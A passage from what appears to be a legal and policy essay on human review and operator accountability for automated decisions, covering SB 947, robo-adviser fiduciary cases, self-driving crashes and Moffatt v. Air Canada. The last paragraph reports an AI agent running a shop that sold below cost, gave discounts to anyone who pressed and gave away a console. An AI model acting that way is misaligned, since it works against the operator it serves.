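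The bill was better on this point in June 2026, when, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), it still required the reviewer to investigate independently. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature also removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced their right to a copy of their data with a right to a description of it. It changed "workers" to "employees" and deleted most references to "deactivation". A California driver whom a platform treats as a contractor is therefore unlikely to get even the limited review that Uber's European drivers fought over.

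The cuts probably helped the bill survive. In October 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion, partly because it required notices for "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported.

Carla's employer would tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She could then ask for a description of the data about her, which might lead her to the scanner. But the law gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. She can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary relief. The $500 penalty is less than a week's pay for most full-time workers, though the state can also seek punitive damages in court.

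SB 947 rightly puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that software was used in a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. In Amsterdam, Uber lost a court case involving three drivers because it could not show what its reviewers had done, and a California employer without records would be in a similar position. However, the act does not define "primarily", so employers will have an incentive to describe the software as one factor among many.

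### Colorado's new act and California's privacy rules

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The 2024 act would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it would have given people an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

It is unclear whether Colorado's new act keeps the "reasonable care" standard or the appeal. Mills attributes the standard to Colorado but describes the old and new acts in the same sentence, so the phrase may belong to the old one. Mills does not mention the appeal. The law firm Proskauer considers the new act broader than Connecticut's, which suggests that much of the old act remains, but this is not evidence that either protection does.

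California's privacy regulator has adopted separate rules on automated decision-making, which employers must follow from January 2027. They apply to larger businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. These businesses must give notice beforehand, explain their use of the software on request and let people opt out.

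A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, but it must still meet its duties to notify and explain. It also does not have to offer the opt-out for hiring software that only assesses whether someone can do the job, provided that the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Many employers will probably prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. With an opt-out, they must run a second, human process for anyone who wants one, whereas an appeal costs them money only when somebody brings it. Opting out protects applicants before the software can make a mistake, but they have to decide without knowing how it will treat them. An appeal comes after the decision, when applicants know they have been rejected and can say why the result is wrong.

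SB 947 leaves these privacy rules in force, so they might give Carla the appeal that SB 947 does not. But they do not apply if her supervisor understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, because the software has then not substantially replaced human judgment. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can lose the right to appeal a decision because a human was properly involved in making it.

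### Can a signature weaken liability?

Human approval of a software decision should make little difference to the employer's liability. The recruiter or supervisor works for the employer, which is liable for discrimination whether the bias came from a person or a program. Chang cites two Supreme Court decisions that support this. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the court held that one discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), it held that a manager's own judgment does not necessarily break the causal link between a subordinate's bias and a dismissal. Neither case involved software, but the reasoning fits a recruiter who approves a biased score.

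SB 947 does not make its human check a defence to discrimination claims. It separately forbids employers from using software to violate civil rights law. The notice to the employee records that the employer relied primarily on the software, which a claimant could use as evidence.

The vendor has more to gain from a rule that requires a person to review every score before a rejection. Under Chang's test, it stops being an agent if recruiters exercise real judgment, and Workday told HR Dive that its products have "a focus on human decision-making". The rule makes that claim easier to make but doesn't ensure real judgment, since the European Commission's hiring experiment found that recruiters can pass on a biased recommendation without trusting it much.

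A recruiter's signature on each rejection also makes a group claim harder to bring, even if it would fail as a defence. When one algorithm is used on a million people, whether it disadvantages older applicants is a single question. If thousands of recruiters have signed the rejections, the defendant can argue that each had their own reasons and that a court must examine those reasons one by one. Few rejected applicants would pay a lawyer to bring an individual claim.

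Lawmakers could reduce this risk without giving up human review. They could require employers to record the software's output alongside the person's final decision. The law could then presume that the software decided unless employers and vendors prove from those records that reviewers regularly departed from its output for good reasons. Workday's motion relies partly on the claim that recruiters made the decisions. If Judge Lin grants the motion, the 15,000 applicants will have to pursue their age claims individually.

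## Robo-advisers and fiduciary duties for AI

A robo-adviser is a firm that invests people's money by algorithm. The client fills in an online questionnaire, and software chooses a portfolio, buys it and adjusts it over the years, often without any employee looking at that client's account. American law allows this and gives the client no general right to human review, but it makes the firm a fiduciary. Robo-advice therefore shows how well operator accountability works when there is very little human review.

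### Care and loyalty

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not spell out advisers' fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court recognised the duty in 1963. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment advisers, gave its fullest account of it in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

The duty of care requires an adviser to understand the client's finances and goals and to have good reason to believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. The adviser must also keep monitoring the account if the client pays for ongoing management. It does not have to recommend the cheapest product if other features of a more expensive one justify the cost.

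The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to place its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Even with that consent, the advice must serve the client's best interest, and the client cannot waive the duty as a whole. The SEC wrote in its draft that advisers must put the client's interest "first", but dropped the word after an industry group objected.

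A footnote in the same document applies all of this to robo-advisers. The SEC can often win by proving negligence, without showing that the firm meant to deceive anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979) that clients cannot sue for damages under the act's main antifraud section, so enforcement of the federal duty depends mostly on the SEC.

### What the SEC expected and what it found

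Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of documents, reproduces guidance for robo-advisers that the SEC's staff issued in February 2017. The staff suggested that firms test their code before and after deploying it, and flag contradictory answers in questionnaires. They also wanted firms to explain how far humans are involved, for example by saying that employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. The staff thus wanted firms to disclose a lack of individual review, but did not ask them to introduce it.

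The SEC staff's guidance offered only suggestions, as the law firm Dechert pointed out in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on "Robo-Advisers"* (2017). Dechert also worried that automated advice might face stricter scrutiny because software leaves an audit trail and human judgment does not. That complaint is fair from the industry's side, but the audit trail is also a good reason to expect accountability to work for robo-advisers. Earnest, by contrast, had no such trail for its underwriters' overrides.

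The SEC's examiners later reviewed robo-advisers and published their findings in November 2021. According to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), nearly every firm received a deficiency letter, which lists problems to fix but is not a penalty. Most had inadequate compliance programmes, and some had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended. Many did not test whether their advice matched clients' objectives, and some used questionnaires that collected only a few facts about the client. More than half used contract terms that limited their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty.

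The examiners did not rely on clients to complain. But they published only a count of firms with poor procedures, without reporting how many clients had unsuitable portfolios. Their findings also came more than four years after the guidance, which had evidently not been enough to make firms test their software.

One rule gives some clients access to a person. A firm that manages much the same portfolio for many people may count as an investment company, like a mutual fund, and have to register as one. The usual exemption requires the firm to let clients speak to staff who know their account. Some firms offered only technical support, or reserved their advisers for people with larger accounts.

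Dechert argued that because fiduciary law is concerned with trustworthiness, a human quality, it treats the consistency of software as a failure to give individual attention. This is a reasonable point, since giving the same advice to two people in the same position is not careless. Dechert's argument that compliance staff, portfolio managers and programmers could not practically coordinate so closely on testing is much weaker, because the examiners found firms that tested their algorithms at least quarterly, often with several of these teams involved.

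### Wealthfront and Hedgeable

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day in December 2018 (SEC, 2018). One was against Wealthfront, which offered tax-loss harvesting, or selling investments that have fallen in value so that the client can deduct the loss from taxable income. If the client buys the same investment again within 30 days, the sale is a "wash sale" and the client cannot use the loss that year. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) that nobody had programmed the software to do this monitoring.

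At least 31% of the enrolled accounts had some wash sales between October 2012 and May 2016. Wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, so the damage was smaller than the share of accounts suggests. An employee reviewing one client's trades could have spotted a sale followed by a repurchase two weeks later, but would probably have taken it for a one-off. Comparing the code with the promise would have revealed the cause for every client.

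Wealthfront paid $250,000 to the Treasury and had to send each client a copy of the order, which did not require it to compensate anyone. Robo-advisers typically charge about 0.25% a year, according to the financial planner Michael Kitces, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022). At that rate, Wealthfront's $11 billion in client assets would bring in $27.5 million a year, so the penalty equaled about three days' fees. The penalty could not have ended the false statement, which had stopped two and a half years earlier.

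Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors. The comparisons included less than 4% of Hedgeable's accounts, which had done better than average, and the competitors' figures were not based on their actual trading models. A reviewer could have examined every client's portfolio without finding this, because the fault was in the advertising. Hedgeable paid a penalty of $80,000. Relative to client assets, that was over 40 times Wealthfront's penalty, although the SEC's announcement gives no sign that Hedgeable did more harm.

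### Schwab's cash

The case against Charles Schwab illustrates what a duty of loyalty adds. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, but it kept between 6% and 29.4% of a client's money in cash, depending on the model portfolio, and deposited that cash with Schwab's own bank. The bank lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the client.

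Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. ThinkAdvisor quotes the SEC's finding that Schwab had set the amount in advance so that the bank would earn a minimum revenue. Schwab's internal models showed that holding this cash would cost clients about as much as an advisory fee whenever other assets did better than cash.

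Suppose Dina invests $50,000. Her cash earns 0.5%, and the bank lends it out at 3% (all figures are invented).

| Share in cash | Dina's year if other assets gain 6% | Dina's year if other assets lose 10% | Bank's income in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$3,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| 10% | +$2,725 | −$4,475 | $125 |
| 20% | +$2,450 | −$3,950 | $250 |

Holding cash lowers Dina's returns in a good year and limits her losses in a bad one, so advising her to keep 10% in cash could be reasonable. The bank earns more from a larger cash share in either case. The example is more favorable to Schwab than the evidence, because the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own data showed clients making less money under most market conditions while taking the same amount of risk.

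A human adviser who reviewed Dina's account would very likely have approved the 10% held in cash, because her portfolio was consistent with her questionnaire and the software's rule. The fault lay in Schwab's reason for choosing the rule, which appeared in its internal analyses and not in any client's file. A reviewer employed by Schwab would also have had a conflict of interest.

*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes care, which concerns whether the professional did the work well, from loyalty, which concerns whose interests the work served. A product can be safe and work as designed while sacrificing the user's interests for profit. Case-by-case review mostly tests whether the software applied its rule correctly, as it did with averaged income in Australia, while a duty of loyalty lets a regulator ask why the firm wanted that rule.

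Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was disgorgement (profit it had to give up) and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. Unlike the Uber fine, the money was to go to the people harmed. Those clients depended on the SEC for compensation because six days earlier a federal judge had dismissed a class action for breach of fiduciary duty over the same cash allocations.

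The order had much less effect on the product. Schwab had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing, but the SEC's announcement mentions no requirement to hold less cash. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*, a page with rates for June 2026, still describes the cash as a required feature on which Schwab Bank earns income. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026* (Sham, 2025) reports that the portfolios still tend to hold more cash than competitors' portfolios.

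Clients now get a decent rate on their cash, which Schwab ties to the yield of one of its money market funds. The rate was 3.21% in June 2026. If the rest of Dina's portfolio gained 6%, holding 10% in cash at that rate would cost her about $140 a year, compared with $275 in the example. The disclosure has also improved, though perhaps not enough. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* warns that the cash lowers performance under "certain market conditions", whereas the SEC had found that it did so under "most" conditions.

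The main weakness of the American duty of loyalty is that a firm can often keep a profitable conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC charged Schwab with hiding its conflict. Disclosure protects Dina only if she reads it, understands it and moves her money, so uptake is a problem here too.

### Two cases from 2025

Neither of the two closest recent cases involves a pure robo-adviser. In one, Two Sigma, an investment manager that trades with computer models, agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm's employees had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but that the firm did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee altered models without authorisation. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected. A reviewer looking at single trades would have had little chance of noticing the problem. People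 inside the firm knew about it but could not get it fixed, as happened to Michigan's policy lawyer with MiDAS.

In August 2025 Vanguard agreed to pay $19.5 million over a service that combines software with human advisers. The advisers' pay could depend partly on enrolling clients in the service, and Vanguard had not properly disclosed this conflict of interest. Because the firm also decides what its advisers are paid for, adding a person to an automated service doesn't guarantee loyalty to the client.

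### One adviser, 10,000 accounts

ZwillGen sees a "supervision paradox" in the spread of AI agents that trade or give advice on their own. One human adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts but could not exercise real judgment over any particular decision. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the adviser would have 12 minutes a year for each account. If the software makes one decision a week for each client, that leaves about 14 seconds per decision, roughly as long as the experts in the grading workshops had for each answer.

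The Advisers Act puts the fiduciary duty on the firm, so the duty remains when software replaces a human adviser. The SEC penalised Wealthfront without having to find a human adviser who had failed a client. ZwillGen concludes that the duty shrinks as human involvement does, and that loyalty "functionally disappears" without a new fiduciary standard. This goes too far for investment advice, and ZwillGen itself accepts that the firm using the AI still owes duties to the client. The worry is better founded in medicine and law, where much of the duty belongs to a licensed individual. If a clinic replaces a doctor with an AI agent, a rule addressed to doctors may no longer bind anyone.

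Vendors pose a harder problem because many advisers rent a "white-label" platform, which they sell under their own name and generally cannot reprogram. The SEC's 2017 guidance gives the example of a third party that discounts an algorithm because the algorithm steers clients into products that earn the third party a fee. The adviser has to disclose this conflict, even though the vendor created it and profits from it. In the 2021 examinations, some advisers on such platforms had no procedures for checking their provider's practices.

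ZwillGen offers two remedies. Lawmakers could impose fiduciary-like duties on developers who sell AI as a substitute for a professional, much as ERISA already binds companies according to the control they exercise, or they could widen product liability so that a foreseeably disloyal design counts as a defect. The first seems better at addressing hidden incentives, because a defect claim normally requires harm and a disloyalty claim may not.

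A developer with a million end users cannot know what is best for each of them, so a full duty of care would be too demanding. But the developer can reasonably promise not to build in an incentive that works against users, or at least not to hide one.

The adviser with 10,000 accounts could still usefully test the software on invented clients, look into unusual results, check a random sample of accounts and ask who earns money from each default setting. But she would be overseeing the system, and the firm should not present her as having approved each client's portfolio, because her main role would then be to take the blame.

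Firms may not keep many human advisers in their robo-advice services. InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reports that Schwab decided to close its robo-adviser service with human advisers in early 2026, after JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank had pulled back from similar services. Schwab's service had charged $300 upfront and $30 a month.

### Information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argues that fiduciary duties should extend to online companies. He compares these companies to doctors and lawyers, who owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty because clients have to reveal sensitive information, cannot judge the work themselves and are easy to exploit. People depend on search engines and social networks in a similar way. These companies know a great deal about their users, who can see very little of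 what the companies do.

The duties Balkin proposed for online companies are lighter than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising and make money from data, but it could not win people's trust and then use their information against them. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a particular restaurant because the restaurant paid for it, while presenting the route as the best one. The driver arrives safely and might never notice, but as with Schwab's cash, the fault is in the company's reason for the recommendation.

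Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia University replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many of the largest technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. A company like Facebook earns its money by holding users' attention and collecting their data. Khan and Pozen argue that if it also owed loyalty to users, its managers would have to serve two groups with opposed interests. Doctors may be tempted to exploit patients, but their whole income does not depend on doing so.

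They also fear that a vague duty would make this business model look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting targeted advertising.

Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute requires loyalty to users, the company must pursue profit within that limit, as it does with environmental or labour law. Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), likewise argues that corporate law leaves room for such duties.

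The robo-adviser cases support Balkin on the legal point. Schwab has shareholders and its advisory subsidiaries owe loyalty to clients, yet nobody thinks this puts its directors in an impossible position. Khan and Pozen look stronger on the commercial point. Schwab kept earning money from its clients' cash once it had disclosed the practice, even under an established fiduciary duty with an experienced regulator. A company that depended on such a conflict for all its revenue would fight much harder to keep it. An information fiduciary law would need to prohibit some practices outright, because one that allowed disclosure and consent to cure most conflicts would probably change little beyond the terms of service.

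### India's data fiduciaries

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the word "fiduciary" very broadly. It calls anyone who determines why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data is about a "data principal". The definition of a data fiduciary is almost the same as the GDPR's definition of a controller. It covers Dina's investment app, but also her landlord's rent software and a bank that turns her down.

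The name came from a government committee led by the former judge B. N. Srikrishna, which argued in 2018 that people have to trust those who hold their data. The committee's draft law included a general duty to process data fairly and reasonably. Parliament left that duty out of the 2023 act, which also has no general duty of loyalty and no equivalent of Article 22.

The duties that do follow are mostly ordinary data protection duties. A data fiduciary must have consent or another lawful ground, keep data secure, report breaches, delete what it no longer needs and answer complaints. If it is likely to use data to make a decision about someone, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. That last duty would help Anna but would not have helped Schwab's clients, whose data were correct.

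Two parts of the act go further. Companies may not process children's data in ways likely to harm their well-being or target advertising at them, restrictions that resemble a duty of loyalty. Companies that the government designates as "significant" data fiduciaries must also carry out impact assessments and hire an independent auditor. The rules published in November 2025 also require them to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

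Penalties for poor security run up to 2.5 billion rupees and go to the state. The act also lets the authorities fine data principals up to 10,000 rupees for conduct such as making a frivolous complaint. It would be strange for a real fiduciary relationship to expose the person it protects to a fine for complaining. The November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties, so there is no enforcement record to compare with the SEC's.

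### When interests are opposed

A duty of loyalty makes sense for Dina's adviser because she hired it to serve her. An employer with one vacancy and 100 applicants cannot act in the best interest of each, since it must reject 99 of them. A police force cannot be loyal to a suspect while trying to establish whether he committed the crime. Treating either as a fiduciary would impose a duty that it would routinely breach, or one so weak that it would require little more than fairness.

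A health plan administrator is an intermediate case because it judges its members' claims and is still their fiduciary under ERISA. This works because members, unlike job applicants, have a common fund. They share an interest in the plan paying valid claims and refusing invalid ones, though not always in the result of a particular claim.

The operator can still owe narrower duties to the person it judges. The law could require an employer to use accurate data, apply a tested method and keep applications confidential, which would bar it from selling an applicant's test results to other employers. Balkin's lighter version of loyalty might cover the duty of confidentiality. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, even though they are trying to convict him. This duty helps the accused a great deal without requiring loyalty to him.

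Loyalty to a person affected by an automated decision has to come from someone who acts for that person rather than for the operator. A defence lawyer owes it to the suspect. Uber's drivers had a union, and patients often have a doctor who appeals for them. Job applicants usually have nobody, but a publicly funded advocate could represent them as a group.

Such a representative needs access to the operator's evidence. Even a loyal defence lawyer cannot question a facial recognition match if she never learns that police used it to find her client.

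## Self-driving cars, chatbots and agents that act before anyone can review

A bank can give a reviewer an hour with a customer's file, but a self-driving car may have only one second to brake, and an appeal cannot undo a collision. Instead of review, operators usually have a person watch the machine continuously and step in when it fails. Uber relied on such people, called safety drivers, when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona.

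### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

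| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Keeps changing the classification, and ignores her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second in case of a false alarm | Looks up at about 1 second |
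| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

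It also found that Uber had made the crash more likely. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. The software could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for that situation. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

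Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at a video of Vasquez before the crash.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. People get worse at noticing a machine's failures as the failures become rarer, so improving the software can make the person watching it less useful. The students in Skitka's study also had difficulty noticing when their aid failed to announce an event.

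### Who answered for Herzberg's death

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, a county attorney who had taken over the case from neighbouring Maricopa County, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, so no court examined its responsibility.

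Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a second phone. They argued that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

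Vasquez neglected a job she had accepted, but it was a job that people do badly, and Uber had designed it. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, which makes the case a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, each with two employees and a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and changed the software to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is limited evidence because Uber already knew which crash it had to prevent.

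Uber made these changes before Polk's decision and almost a year before the NTSB published its report. A fatal crash is hard to hide, and Uber could not keep testing in Arizona without the state's permission. But no one investigates a wrongly refused loan, and the bank can keep using the same software to refuse people.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber built its system and employed the person watching it. Tesla's customers have to supervise its driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, themselves while it steers and controls the car's speed. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes Tesla's strategy in lawsuits over Autopilot as blaming the driver. That strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that crash had been drinking.

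*Benavides v. Tesla* was the first such trial to involve a victim outside the car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

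In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant (The Express Tribune, 2025), so the judgment does not make him pay the remaining $86 million.

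Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can divide responsibility. These jurors assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, but still held Tesla liable for selling a system that made his inattention more dangerous.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot where it was unsuitable, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups to support Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these was standard in 2019. It adds that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for obstacles beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The brief also argues that carmakers will stop introducing new safety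 features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one.

The accelerator argument is good, because a driver pressing the pedal can hardly expect the car to stop. The argument from industry custom is weaker. General Motors had been selling a system with a driver-facing camera, restricted to mapped highways, since 2017. Also in 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers, following a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. The risk was therefore well known two years before McGee's crash exposed it.

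Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $170 million.

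The plaintiffs might well have lost without a forensic expert. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the expert recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Many families could not afford such an expert, and most cases end before a jury hears the evidence. In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

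Tesla strengthened Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers well before the Miami verdict, through a recall of about two million American cars in December 2023 that followed a federal safety investigation. Changes also came before damages in Michigan and Australia.

### A named company for every self-driving car

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in Great Britain, sets out in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car, because the government did not want to leave juries to divide the blame. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without needing someone to watch it and be ready to step in immediately. A company therefore cannot meet this test by adding a safety driver to a car with unsafe software.

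The act distinguishes three roles:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company that answers for how the car drives, usually its manufacturer or the developer of its software. Every authorised car must have one.
- **The licensed operator of vehicles with no user in charge** runs services such as robotaxis, in which nobody on board is ready to drive. It has to oversee the journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The first two roles can belong to the same company.
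- **The user-in-charge** sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but has to take over if the car asks them to and gives them enough time. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

Under this scheme, a user-in-charge could watch a film during the journey, and if the car ran a red light, the authorities would pursue the company.

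Injured people claim from the car's insurer under an earlier 2018 act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would greatly help someone in Angulo's position, because he would not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer would take on that dispute, and it can afford forensic experts.

The regulator can require companies to collect and report safety data. A company that breaks the rules can be fined, be ordered to change its practices, or lose its authorisation. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government can also order a company to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies as a result. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB did in Tempe.

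However, the immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because it covers only authorised cars, and both Uber's test car and Autopilot needed a person to watch the road. The act deals with driver assistance such as Autopilot mainly by restricting how companies advertise it, so that customers do not mistake it for self-driving. These restrictions begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

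Little of the act is in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that rules against tampering with a car's software took effect in January 2026. Permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, but without the civil penalties for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert. The central provisions, including the immunity, have not yet taken effect. The government had planned to implement the whole act in 2026 but has delayed this until late 2027, according to the encyclopedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. There is almost no enforcement yet by which to judge the design.

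### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that answers customers by chatbot also gives up the chance to check each answer before the customer relies on it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused.

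Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

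Air Canada therefore lost under the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision is sensible, but it does not bind other courts, and such a small award will hardly deter an airline. If one in 50 misled customers brought a claim like his and won, the damages would average about C$13 per misled customer.

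Moffatt's complaint may have done more to change the chatbot than the award did. A year before the decision, an Air Canada employee admitted to him that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still would not pay him.

### California's AB 316

A California statute, AB 316, rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

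AB 316 does not create strict liability. The injured person still has to prove a case, usually negligence or a defective product, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The exception for foreseeability could be large. A company cannot argue that its AI acted on its own, but it can still argue that it could not have predicted what the AI would do. With a very autonomous system, those two arguments are nearly the same. Courts could limit the overlap by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, an airline may be unable to predict its chatbot's exact words, but it can predict that some answers about refunds will be wrong.

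### Agents that take thousands of small steps

The chatbot in Moffatt's case only answered questions. An AI agent also acts, for example by sending emails, buying goods or giving instructions to other software, and it can take many steps towards a goal without asking anyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what people wanted, but it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and the shop lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console.

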